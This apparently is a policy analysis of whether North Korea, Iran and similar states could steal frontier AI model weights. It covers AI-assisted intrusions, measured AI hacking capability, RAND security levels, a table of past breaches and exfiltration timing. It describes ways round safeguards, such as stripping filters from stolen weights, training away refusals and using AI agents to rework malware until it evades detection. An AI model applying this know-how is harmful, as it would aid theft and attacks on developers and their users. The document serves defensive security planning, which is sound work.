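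Anthropic's report contains evidence that this can happen quickly. Suspected members of the criminal group ShinyHunters used AI in several data thefts. In one, they went from one developer's stolen token to full control of the victim's cloud account in about three hours. In another, they took more than a terabyte from a technology provider. The Bybit hackers had spent 16 days in Safe's cloud account, though partly because they wanted to stay hidden until the right moment. Anthropic does not say how well the criminals' victims were protected, and it chose cases because they were notable, so they don't show what usually happens.

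Another criminal in the report tried to get access to an unreleased Claude model. He stole access keys from a company that supplies AI services, then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. He never got access, which would have let him use the model but not given him its weights. The case still shows that one person using AI can try many ways into the industry at once.

AI could let a ten-person team at level OC3 on RAND's scale do some of the work of a larger OC4 team, such as reading stolen files and writing hacking tools. It would not give the team wiretaps or officers who can recruit an employee in person.

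### How capable the models are

The UK government's AI Security Institute measures the length of the hacking tasks that AI models can complete, based on how long a human expert would need for them. In late 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling about every eight months. In early 2026 it put the doubling time at a little under five months, and later models exceeded that trend.

The institute also tests models on simulated company networks. One simulation has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and the institute estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all the steps, in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no staff looking for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result is good evidence that a model can take over a weakly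 defended network, but not that it could copy model weights unnoticed.

The hackers in Anthropic's Iranian cases used older or smaller models and did not have Mythos. Anthropic says it found no hacking with its Mythos or Fable models. Access restrictions may therefore be keeping the strongest tools from mid-tier states, at least for now.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit how long that will last. The institute found that two leading ones were four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. If the length of the tasks models can handle doubles every five months, that lag means the open-weight models can handle tasks about 40 to 60 per cent as long as the best closed models can. If the lag stays the same, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview's April performance between August and November 2026. Ari Ben Am told Cybersecurity Dive that Iran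 might also use Chinese models inside a program such as Claude Code, as some Chinese hackers have done.

### Who gains most from AI

China and Russia are also using AI, often more ambitiously. According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic has high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations in 2025. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a Russian group whose AI agents tested its malware against security products and rebuilt it until the products could not detect it. Google wrote in May 2026 that attackers were moving from early experiments to "industrial-scale" use of AI.

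North Korea and Iran may therefore remain as far behind China and Russia as before, but the risk to an AI developer depends on how their abilities compare with its defences. If those defences stay the same while every attacker improves, a group that would have failed in 2024 may succeed in 2027.

AI models might help a mid-tier state most by finding zero-days. Anthropic found a Chinese-speaking team, including two undergraduates, that had set Claude to search for flaws in network equipment around the clock. One of the team's automated searches produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Google attributed at least ten zero-days exploited in 2025 to Chinese state groups. The two numbers are not directly comparable, since a possible flaw may turn out to be useless. North Korea could presumably also find a few students capable of running such searches.

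Defenders can run the same search on their own systems, and a frontier developer can use a model it has not yet released. A lead of four to seven months over open-weight models would give the developer time to fix many of the flaws that attackers are likely to find. AI also helps against simpler attacks. Some of HexagonalRodent's targets, for example, used it to find the backdoors in coding tests.

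A developer gets this benefit only if it acts on what its models find. It also has to secure the AI tools its staff use, since hackers used one of Binance's AI tools against the company. Some defences do not depend on who has the better model. If the hardware limits how fast data can leave the servers, a hacker with AI still cannot copy the weights any faster than that.

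## Why North Korea or Iran would want frontier weights

North Korea and Iran already use American AI models through false accounts, and they can download open-weight models for free. Stealing a frontier developer's weights would be worth the trouble only if the copy let them do something that neither option allows. The case is strongest for hacking. For most other purposes, the advantage would be small or last only a few months.

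### What they can get without stealing weights

False accounts are easy to replace. Anthropic describes a platform that gave covert access to Claude to scientists in countries Anthropic does not serve. The company banned the platform's accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days. Hackers can also buy access from resellers, who open accounts in bulk with false identities and stolen payment cards. Some resellers cheat their customers. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold cheap "Claude" access that was really a different model, and the group's software stole the buyers' logins.

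The company that runs a model can still see much of what these users type, and that company may not be the one they think they are using. Anthropic says that the Chinese company DeepSeek forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers. One customer was working with data from an agency linked to Russia's defence ministry, and the forwarded requests contained working logins for a government database.

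An open-weight model on a state's own computers solves both problems, but it is less capable than the best closed models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that open-weight models generally lag by about four months.

That lag limits how long stolen weights stay valuable. A thief who starts copying a model the size of Kimi K3 on its release day would need nine days at 16 megabits per second. If setting it up takes another month, the thief has less than three months before an open-weight model is about as good. At one megabit per second, that open-weight model would be released before the copying finished. A thief who took a model before its release would have longer.

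Open-weight models could also fall further behind frontier models. Anthropic alleges that Alibaba, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models, trained several of them on Claude's reasoning. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026. If American developers learned to block this kind of copying, the gap might widen and make stolen weights more valuable.

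### What it takes to run a trillion-parameter model

A model normally runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the memory of AI accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic that models use. The table shows how many 80-gigabyte accelerators a trillion-parameter model needs. The last column includes a fifth more memory for the data that builds up during conversations.

| Bits per parameter | Size of the weights | Accelerators for the weights alone | With a fifth more memory |
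|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,000 GB | 25 | 30 |
| 8 | 1,000 GB | 13 | 15 |
| 4 | 500 GB | 7 | 8 |

Using fewer bits usually reduces accuracy somewhat, but a thief might accept that to run the model on a single server with eight accelerators. The chips would cost about $240,000, at roughly $30,000 each before any smuggler's markup. Frontier developers rarely publish the size of their models, and a model with three trillion parameters would need about three times as many chips.

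A patient user might not need accelerators. To produce each token, a computer has to read every weight the model uses for that token, and many large models use only a small part of their weights at a time. Moonshot's Kimi K2, for example, has about a trillion parameters but uses 32 billion per token, or 16 gigabytes at four bits each. An ordinary server with enough memory can read about half a terabyte per second, so it could produce at most about 30 tokens per second, and fewer in practice. At ten tokens per second, it would write about 860,000 tokens a day, enough for a few people asking questions but too slow for many AI agents working at once.

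The thief would also need software that can run the model. Free programs can run most published designs, but a closed model may have its own design, which engineers would have to reproduce exactly. The developer's serving software is far smaller than the weights, so a competent thief would try to copy it too. If the developer runs its models on chips that Google or Amazon designed for their own data centres, the engineers would have to adapt that software to whatever chips they could get. A small, experienced team could probably do this in weeks or months.

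### Computers and engineers in North Korea

In October 2026 North Korea showed its first official chatbot, Fountain of Wisdom. Tom's Hardware's *North Korea shows off new 'Fountain of Wisdom' AI chatbot* reports that Kim Il Sung University's AI institute developed it with a company that sells smartphones. It answers questions about science and technology, and an on-screen notice forbids questions about politics.

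A banner at the exhibition presented the model as North Korea's own, but according to New Atlas' *North Korea launches its own chatbot known as Fountain of Wisdom*, the developers probably built it on an open-weight model such as Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen. If so, North Korea has people who can install and adapt an existing model, which is most of what they would have to do with stolen weights. New Atlas also quotes the research group 38 North as saying that the country's lack of large data centres could limit its use of the most advanced models. This shortage would prevent North Korea from offering a frontier model to the whole country, but it could still run one for a few hundred hackers and weapons engineers.

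North Korea's access to chips is harder to judge. The human rights group HRF describes a report that found signs of progress in North Korean AI despite an apparent inability to get advanced chips. A defector quoted in NK Insider's *Overseas experts worry how North Korea might use AI* named high-performance hardware and internet access among the main obstacles. State media said in 2025 that Kim Il Sung University had built its own cloud computing system, according to Regime Watch's *National Exhibition of IT Successes Continues in DPRK*, but the announcement doesn't establish which chips the system uses. A state that has smuggled missile parts could probably smuggle one or two servers, but smuggling thousands of chips would be harder.

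North Korea's published AI research is sparse. 38 North's *North Korea’s International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) found 161 publications between 2017 and 2023, which ranked the country 145th in the world, though the database left out North Korea's domestic journals. The state has had a dedicated AI research institute since 2013, according to 38 North's *North Korea’s Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024). Running a finished model takes much less research skill than training one.

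Hackers can also run models on computers they have broken into. eSecurity Planet's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* reports that suspected Chinese hackers installed and ran an open-weight model in their victims' cloud accounts. North Korean hackers could do the same with stolen weights, but they would risk someone finding the files and tracing the theft.

### Iran's position

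Iran has more AI researchers than North Korea, and American export rules also prevent it from legally buying advanced chips. In March 2025 its government unveiled a prototype of a national AI platform, which officials said would keep working if the country lost its connection to the global internet. The government cut that connection in January 2026, and a model hosted inside the country would be useful during such shutdowns. However, the platform's developers relied on open-source models, which Iran can keep using without stealing weights.

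The war gives Iran another reason to keep any installation small. American or Israeli aircraft could destroy a large data centre, but a single server fits in any building with enough power and cooling.

### Secrecy and freedom from bans

A developer could not monitor how hackers used a stolen model. North Korea has reason to want this, because its hackers' questions can reveal their targets and methods. It also watches its own people closely. Park Min-ju, a South Korean specialist quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *North using generative AI to train hackers, conduct research, experts say* (2025), thinks North Korea very likely lets trainee hackers use ChatGPT only under supervision. If the state ran a model on its closed network, trainees could use it without access to a foreign website.

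But open-weight models offer the same secrecy, and Kimsuky has already begun using AI models on its own computers. Secrecy is therefore a better reason to download a model than to steal one.

### Stronger hacking tools

Hackers could gain more from stolen weights because developers closely guard their best models' hacking abilities. Anthropic reports that Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to collect examples of Claude Fable's hacking skills to train its own model. The safeguards spoiled the results, and Zhipu switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model, which it thought were less protected. Someone who stole the weights could leave out the filters that check requests, since these run outside the model, and could use further training to weaken the model's own tendency to refuse.

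A lead of a few months is also worth more in hacking than in most other work. Hackers who find a zero-day with a stolen model can keep exploiting the flaw after open-weight models have caught up, as long as nobody else finds and fixes it. They could also look for flaws that defenders have found with the same model but not yet fixed. Google said in May 2026 that groups associated with China and North Korea were actively using AI for cyberattacks, so at least some North Korean hackers would know how to use a better model.

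Much of this is easier to get without stealing weights. The Chinese-speaking team that found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month used Claude through accounts that Anthropic later banned. To run stolen weights, North Korea would have to find its own computing power, and searching continuously for zero-days would take far more of it than answering a few hackers' questions.

### Weapons research

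Anthropic looked at 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states, which it did not name, and found about 35 research projects. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have had military uses. In at least one case, Anthropic's filters limited a researcher working on dangerous bird flu viruses to older, weaker Claude models, which Anthropic judged provided mainly clerical help. A copy of a frontier model without filters could offer more help.

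Even so, a model cannot supply fissile material, engines for testing or a secure laboratory. North Korea built nuclear weapons and long-range missiles before such models existed. A frontier model would mainly help it calculate, program and read foreign research faster, and open-weight models already provide much of that help.

In February 2026 Kim Jong Un claimed that a new rocket launcher used AI to improve its accuracy, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update, February 25, 2026* (2026). If so, the launcher probably uses a small program built for aiming. A language model that needs a whole server would be of little use in the launcher.

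### Ransom and sale

Criminals already hold AI data to ransom. Infosecurity Magazine reports that in the second quarter of 2026 gangs stole models, source code and research from technology, healthcare, drug and media companies in North America and Europe, then threatened to publish them. SecurityBrief US describes one case in which the victim made AI tools for generating media.

A frontier developer might pay a lot to keep its weights private, but it could never be sure that the thief had deleted every copy. An American company would also break sanctions law by paying North Korea. Even a secret payment of $100 million would be less than 2 per cent of the $6.3 billion that North Korean hackers took from Binance in October 2026, and that theft didn't require the victim to agree to pay. So money alone is a poor reason for North Korea's best hackers to switch targets. Iran has no comparable income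 from cryptocurrency theft and might find a ransom more attractive.

Selling the weights would also be difficult. A buyer would need chips, would want proof that the files were genuine, and could resell them. The price would fall as open-weight models caught up. Criminals already pay for stolen accounts, so a state could instead rent out access to the stolen model, but it would need more chips and would reveal the theft.

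### Prestige

A stolen model would do little for a government's reputation abroad, because the government could not explain where the model came from. At home, the North Korean government can present almost any chatbot as a national achievement, as it already does with Fountain of Wisdom, because few citizens have another to compare it with. Iranians know foreign chatbots better, so they would be more likely to notice if a domestic model were much stronger, but also if it resembled the original.

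### A gift or trade to Russia or China

North Korea could offer the weights to a country with the computers to run them. Russia is the more likely partner, because it has more computing power than North Korea but no frontier developer of its own. The two countries already have contacts in AI. In 2025, the director of Kim Il Sung University's AI institute said that North Korea was sending students and researchers to Russia, and he called sanctions a serious obstacle to cooperation (The Moscow Times, *North Korea Seeks AI Collaboration With Russia*, 2025). Weights on a hard disk would be easier to get past those sanctions than a shipment of chips.

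In return for a copy of the weights, North Korea could ask Russia for chips or for time on Russian computers. Using Russian computers would let Russia read North Korean hackers' requests, so North Korea would lose secrecy, one of the main attractions of having the weights. It would also have little left to bargain with after handing over the copy.

China has its own capable hackers and AI companies, so it has less need of North Korea's help. But its companies do want the abilities of American models. Anthropic says that since February 2026 it has found further campaigns by seven Chinese AI companies to copy Claude's abilities. Full weights would be more useful to them than answers collected from Claude, but a company that built a product on stolen weights would risk lawsuits and sanctions if anyone recognised them.

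### Who has been taking AI models and research

The state hackers most clearly linked to stealing AI research are a Chinese group that Google calls UNC6508. iTnews' *Chinese-linked hackers targeted US, Canadian research facilities* reports that the group spied on American and Canadian academic, medical and military research institutions between September 2023 and November 2025. It looked for information on several subjects, including AI, military strategy, unmanned vehicles and medicine.

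Spying on research institutions differs from breaking into a frontier developer. In February 2026, Google said it had not observed state-backed or similarly advanced groups attacking frontier models directly, but had seen private companies repeatedly try to copy models' abilities by querying them.

Infosecurity Magazine's account of Google's September report does not name any North Korean or Iranian group among those stealing AI models or research. That fits the two countries' incentives, since North Korea's best hackers have made billions from cryptocurrency and both countries can use AI without stealing weights. Their incentive to steal weights could grow quickly if developers blocked false accounts or Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models.

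Iran might also decide that damaging an AI developer was worth more than copying its model. The hackers who attacked Stryker wiped tens of thousands of devices and then boasted about it. A similar attack on an AI developer would immediately disrupt its business, which secretly copying the weights would not do, and Iran would need no accelerators to benefit from it.

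## Would security that fails against China or Russia stop these states?

Security that fails against China or Russia would still stop North Korea, Iran or Vietnam if breaking it requires something those three states lack. The best-documented break-ins, including some by China and Russia, mostly did not require anything those three states lack. Hackers deceived an employee, guessed a password or exploited a known flaw, then found a credential that gave them more access.

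### The break-ins compared

The table compares eight operations by mid-tier states with one by China and one by Russia. The last column lists the control that would most likely have stopped each operation. These are judgements, because hackers blocked by one control often look for a way round it.

| Case | Entry | Reach inside | Time unnoticed | Taken or damaged | Control that would have stopped it |
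|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bybit, 2025 (North Korea) | Tampered software project | Supplier's cloud account and web page | 17 days | $1.5 billion | Regular comparison of the live page with the approved version |
| Binance, 2026 (North Korea) | Fake job interview | Two more engineers' computers, then the signing service | At least nine days | $6.3 billion | No deployment tokens on laptops |
| 3CX, 2022–2023 (North Korea) | Tampered program on an employee's own computer | Systems that build the company's app | Nearly a year | Not known | Logins only from company computers |
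| Californian defence contractor, 2024 (North Korea) | Worker hired under a false identity | Company files | About 74 days | Restricted military data | Regular work in person with colleagues |
| Oregon defence contractor, April 2022 (North Korea, alleged) | Probably a known software flaw | Unclassified files | Over a month | Over 3,000 GB, compressed, according to the Rim indictment | Limit on outgoing data |
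| Stryker, 2026 (Iran) | Administrator's account, according to unnamed sources | Device-management system | Not known | Nearly 80,000 devices wiped, according to the same sources | Second administrator's approval |
| Peach Sandstorm's victims, 2023 (Iran) | Guessed passwords | Cloud accounts and directories | Not published | Data from a small number of victims | Second login step |
| Asian corporation (Vietnam, suspected) | Deceptive emails to managers | Over 40 computers and the system that manages logins | Stayed at least a year, despite discovery | Not known | Separate logins for critical systems |
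| Microsoft email, 2023 (China) | Stolen signing key | Email of 22 organisations | Weeks, though the key may have gone in 2021 | About 60,000 emails from the State Department alone | Retiring the key on schedule |
| SolarWinds, 2019–2020 (Russia) | Not known | Systems that build its updates | At least 15 months | Access to about 100 companies and nine federal agencies | Building each update twice, separately, and comparing the results |

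RAND puts most controls of this kind at SL3 or below. A second login step is at SL1, while approval by several people, frequent checks of systems against a clean copy, and dedicated devices for work on the weights are at SL3. The main exception is a hardware-enforced limit on outgoing data, which RAND first requires at SL4. Defences well short of those meant for leading states would therefore have stopped most of these attacks, had they been in place and working.

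Restricting access to a small group helps less than one might expect. According to Cybernews' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 billion attack*, a person familiar with the theft said that only a limited number of Binance's engineers had direct access to its wallets. The hackers had learned in June who was on the wallet team, and they needed only one member's token.

RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to a model's weights. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless access was cut to the low tens of people, while others thought such a large cut was unnecessary or impractical. RAND suggests easing the conflict by having researchers work with the weights through restricted software that makes the weights hard to copy.

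### Failures that only some states could exploit

A developer would probably be safe from North Korea and Iran if its defences failed only against attackers who tamper with its equipment before delivery. None of the cases in the table involved such tampering, which usually requires access to factories or shipping that a small, heavily sanctioned state doesn't have.

A developer is also fairly safe from these states for now if breaching its defences takes several zero-days used together. Google attributed five zero-days to North Korea in 2024 and none in 2025, so an operation that needed four would use most of what the country is known to find in a good year. AI models that search for software flaws could change this quickly.

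The ability to exploit dishonest employees separates these states from China and Russia less clearly. North Korea already gets its own people hired under false names and pays Americans to help them. People acting for it also spent months meeting employees of the trading platform Drift before the theft there. If a developer could withstand everything except a recruited insider, states other than China and Russia might also be able to recruit one.

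If hackers can get past the defences by deceiving an engineer and using a leftover token, all of these states can get in. Chinese hackers entered Microsoft's network in 2021 with a token copied from an engineer's infected computer, and Russian hackers later got into Microsoft by guessing the password of an old test account. North Korean and Iranian hackers have used the same methods. A breach by a leading state is therefore weak evidence that only a leading state could have done it.

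The two groups of states may differ most clearly at the last step, copying the weights out. Suppose a separate device limits how much data the model servers can send. China might be able to tamper with that device during manufacture. North Korean hackers who had taken over the servers but could not alter the device would still be subject to the limit. Such security could therefore stop North Korea but not China, even if both had deceived the same engineer.

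### RAND's feasibility scores

RAND's experts scored, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), how feasible each of 38 attack vectors would be for attackers at each of five levels of operational capacity. A score roughly represents how likely a single operation at that level is to succeed. RAND collected estimates, showed the experts its provisional scores and held workshops where they could debate them. Some experts gave ranges or comments instead of figures, so the final scores are rounded judgements of where opinion centred.

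RAND scored attacks against a hypothetical average technology company with only widely available security, equivalent to SL1, so the scores probably overstate how easily the same attack would work against a well-guarded developer. If an attack is meant to overcome a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, RAND assumed that the company also had that defence.

An attack counts as successful if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if several steps remain. Running code on a random employee's computer with no useful permissions would not count. If Binance had been guarding weights, infecting the computer of the engineer who held the deployment token would have counted. The experts also had to consider whether the attacker would accept the attack's cost and risk, so a low score can reflect reluctance as well as inability.

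RAND treats an attack vector as feasible if it scores above 1. By that measure, eight of the 38 vectors are feasible for OC4 or OC5 attackers but not for anyone at OC3 or below. Most of the other 30 are presumably feasible for OC3 attackers too, since attackers have already used the vast majority of the vectors on the list. A developer that closed only the eight would leave most of the routes to its weights open.

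The measures RAND first requires at SL4 suggest what some of the eight involve. They include protecting stored weights against eavesdropping and vetting investors and others who could influence the company. This is only a clue, because RAND also added measures as backups in case other controls fail.

### If a North Korean operation counts as OC4

A top-priority North Korean operation could plausibly count as OC4. A developer secured only to SL3 would then face up to eight more attack vectors, though some of these may be feasible only for OC5.

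North Korea would not necessarily be good at all of these attacks. Each score describes the best attacker in the category at that attack, so the OC4 score for wiretapping probably overstates what North Korea could do. The experts also agreed less about OC4 and OC5 than about the lower levels, particularly over physical break-ins, supply chains and human intelligence.

A developer at SL3 would be vulnerable to both China and North Korea, but China could try far more often. RAND estimates that the most capable countries can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, whereas North Korea's alleged budget might pay for several at once.

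These states may differ least from China and Russia in their ability to exploit weaknesses in a company's staff and procedures. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated exploiting such weaknesses, and using human intelligence, as highly feasible for attackers at every level from OC1 to OC5. The ratings apply only partly to model weights because they concern research know-how, which an employee can give away in conversation.

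### An illustration: copying one terabyte

The illustrative figures below show how long a thief would need to copy one terabyte (1,000 gigabytes). Kimi K3 is larger, at 1.56 terabytes. The figures do not describe any developer's network. The last column assumes that the defender has a 1 per cent chance of noticing the thief each day.

| Rate | Time needed | Chance of finishing unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
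| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 99.9% |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 91% |
| Limit of 1 gigabyte a day | 1,000 days | 0.004% |

The top row makes theft look easier than it is, because a defender is more likely to notice a fast transfer than a slow one. Under the strict limit in the bottom row, the transfer would take 1,000 days. By then the model would be nearly three years old, and anyone could probably download a better one for free. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size would cut the time to 250 days, which is still probably too long for the theft to be worthwhile.

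A real developer could not apply a limit this low to its entire service, because one gigabyte holds roughly 250 million tokens of plain text and a popular chatbot writes far more than that in a day. The developer could set a separate limit for each group of servers, but a thief who controlled 100 groups, each limited to one gigabyte, could copy a different part of the model from each and finish in ten days. The limit therefore has to apply to the total data leaving all the servers that hold the model, minus what customers' replies can account for. This may partly explain why RAND's experts disagreed so sharply about whether output limits work.

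### An illustration: twenty attempts

RAND notes that its scores describe one operation, and that many attempts would have a higher combined chance of success. Suppose each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success and the result of one does not affect the others. The chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is then 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 per cent. With a 1 per cent chance per attempt, it is 18 per cent. These percentages are also illustrative, since no one knows the real chance for any developer.

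Real attempts are not independent, mainly because they face the same defences. For example, there might be a 10 per cent chance that the developer has a hidden weakness, which each attempt would then have an even chance of finding. If there is no weakness, every attempt fails. The first attempt still has a 5 per cent chance of success, but 20 attempts together have only about a 10 per cent chance.

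Hackers also learn from their failures, as they did from the June infection at Binance, so a failed attempt can make the next one more likely to succeed. But a clumsy first attempt may prompt defenders to warn staff and cancel old tokens.

A state that can make only a few serious attempts gains much less from repetition. If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of three independent attempts succeeds is about 14 per cent. Reducing the chance of success per attempt is therefore particularly valuable against mid-tier states, which have fewer experienced teams.

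### Stealing money and stealing weights

North Korea's record comes mostly from cryptocurrency theft, where defenders have very little time to react. Most of the money stolen from Binance left its wallets within about 20 minutes.

Binance struggled to stop the later withdrawals even after it noticed the attack. Mynavi News' *Binance、約1兆円規模の暗号資産被害の手口を公表* (2026) explains that the hackers' control of the Ethereum wallet was recorded on the blockchain, so shutting down Binance's own withdrawal system did not cancel it. Several parties shared control of the wallet's key as a precaution against theft. This slowed Binance's response, because no one person could revoke the hackers' access at once and the company had to carry out a special procedure instead.

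An AI developer can stop a copy in progress by disconnecting the servers, which leaves the thief with an incomplete model. If outgoing data is limited, the developer may have days or weeks to notice the theft. Once the copy is complete, the developer cannot freeze or replace what it has lost, whereas Binance could do so in part.

For the hackers who robbed Binance, breaking into an AI developer would therefore be familiar, but getting the weights out would be much harder. Their record is good evidence that they could reach an engineer with access to the weights. It is little evidence of whether they could get a terabyte past a working limit on outbound data, because they never had to do that to rob an exchange.

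### What developers say their security withstands

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the entire industry. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its "ASL-3" protections, which include its security controls. It expects to keep meeting a standard under which stealing weights would not make individuals and fairly small teams much more likely to cause a catastrophe. That standard calls for precautions against "opportunistic theft", which fits OC2 better than a months-long North Korean operation.

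Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could automate AI research or replace scarce experts in making new biological or chemical weapons. But it says it cannot commit alone to meeting these industry-wide recommendations. Its own plans include research projects on protecting weights from the world's best-resourced attackers. It said in April that it had launched these projects, but they reflect its ambitions more than its present defences.

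Anthropic (2026) gives more detail on some of the company's controls in a non-binding list from October 2024, when many of them were already in place. Under the plan, employees would get only temporary access to weights, after a colleague approved the request and they confirmed it with a hardware key. Laptops would run only approved software, and fake model weights would act as bait for intruders. Temporary access would remove the sort of leftover token that the Binance hackers found. The software rule might have blocked the malicious copy of pyenv, a programmers' tool, that Help Net Security says the coding test installed. A hacker can sometimes get past such a rule by feeding harmful instructions to a program the company already trusts.

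Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard had a clear gap in its coverage of insiders. In May 2025 the company changed its policy to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders from the attackers the standard was meant to stop. It had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". A North Korean hired under a false name would apparently have fallen outside the standard, even though many companies have unknowingly hired such workers.

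The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also used RAND's scale, recommending security at about SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, and up to SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 described the kinds of security controls its more dangerous models would need, but did not tie them to RAND's levels. Neither document claims that the company could keep out North Korea.

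Outside assessments have mostly examined these promises, not the defences themselves. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, says Anthropic's main argument for the 2026 rewrite is that less responsible companies could take the lead if it slowed down to add safeguards and its rivals did not. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic has promised only to make a good argument for safety and that "They decide what is a good argument." Anthropic says it aims to have independent reviewers assess its risk reports, which would partly answer his objection if they could examine its security closely.

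In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues at RAND (2025) compared ways of enforcing better security by studying seven American systems of security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They rated the security that self-regulation would achieve as low. Government-enforced standards were the only option they described as defending against nation-states, but also the most burdensome for companies. These ratings apply to systems of rules, so they do not measure how well any one developer is protected.

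The most direct public evidence comes from actual attacks. In the spring of 2026, two tampered packages ran malware inside OpenAI, but nobody is known to have tried to reach the model weights, so the attacks did not test the controls around them.

### Is partial security worth having?

Security that China could defeat might still be worth paying for, because it could delay other states. If Chinese hackers copied a model, other states might get it from them. North Korean hackers have allegedly stolen data from a Chinese energy company and have broken into a Russian missile maker, so they might steal the model's weights from China. But China would have good reason to guard the weights, and a second theft would take time. Even a few months' delay would remove much of the model's value, since open-weight models would be catching up.

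Gaps are a more serious problem. RAND warns that extra spending on defenses against one category of attack does not make up for a weakness in another. A developer could spend heavily on finding zero-days and still unknowingly hire a North Korean programmer. Partial security makes sense only if it gives moderate protection against every common route of attack. RAND generally advises companies to get the controls at one security level working well before investing in the next, because costs rise steeply with each level.

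Anthropic's argument about competition applies mainly to the more demanding measures, such as rebuilding data centres and isolating researchers, which could slow a company enough for a rival to overtake it. Removing tokens from laptops, requiring a second approval and checking new employees in person would slow it much less, so competition is a poor reason to leave open the routes that North Korea and Iran already use.

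AI could make today's partial security inadequate within a year or two, which is a good reason to prioritize limits on outgoing data.

The best argument for partial security is that it reduces the number of possible thieves and makes the remaining ones work harder. Chinese hackers who can no longer get in by deceiving an engineer may have to use up zero-days or risk exposing an agent, so they would try less often. Keeping out North Korea would also prevent some harm even if China still stole the model. China already has capable models of its own, whereas North Korea could use a stolen one to expand the thefts that help pay for its weapons. But China has far more computers on which to run stolen weights, so stopping only the weaker thieves could leave the largest risk in place.

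The security developers need may also depend on diplomacy. Anthropic recommends that they prepare for the strongest plausible attacker not bound by a credible safety regime, and says that members of such a regime need not treat one another as threats to their weights. If China and Russia ever joined one and kept to it, North Korea could become the strongest attacker developers should prepare for. A developer would then need to know whether its defences could stop a patient North Korean team, and none has yet published a test that shows whether they could.
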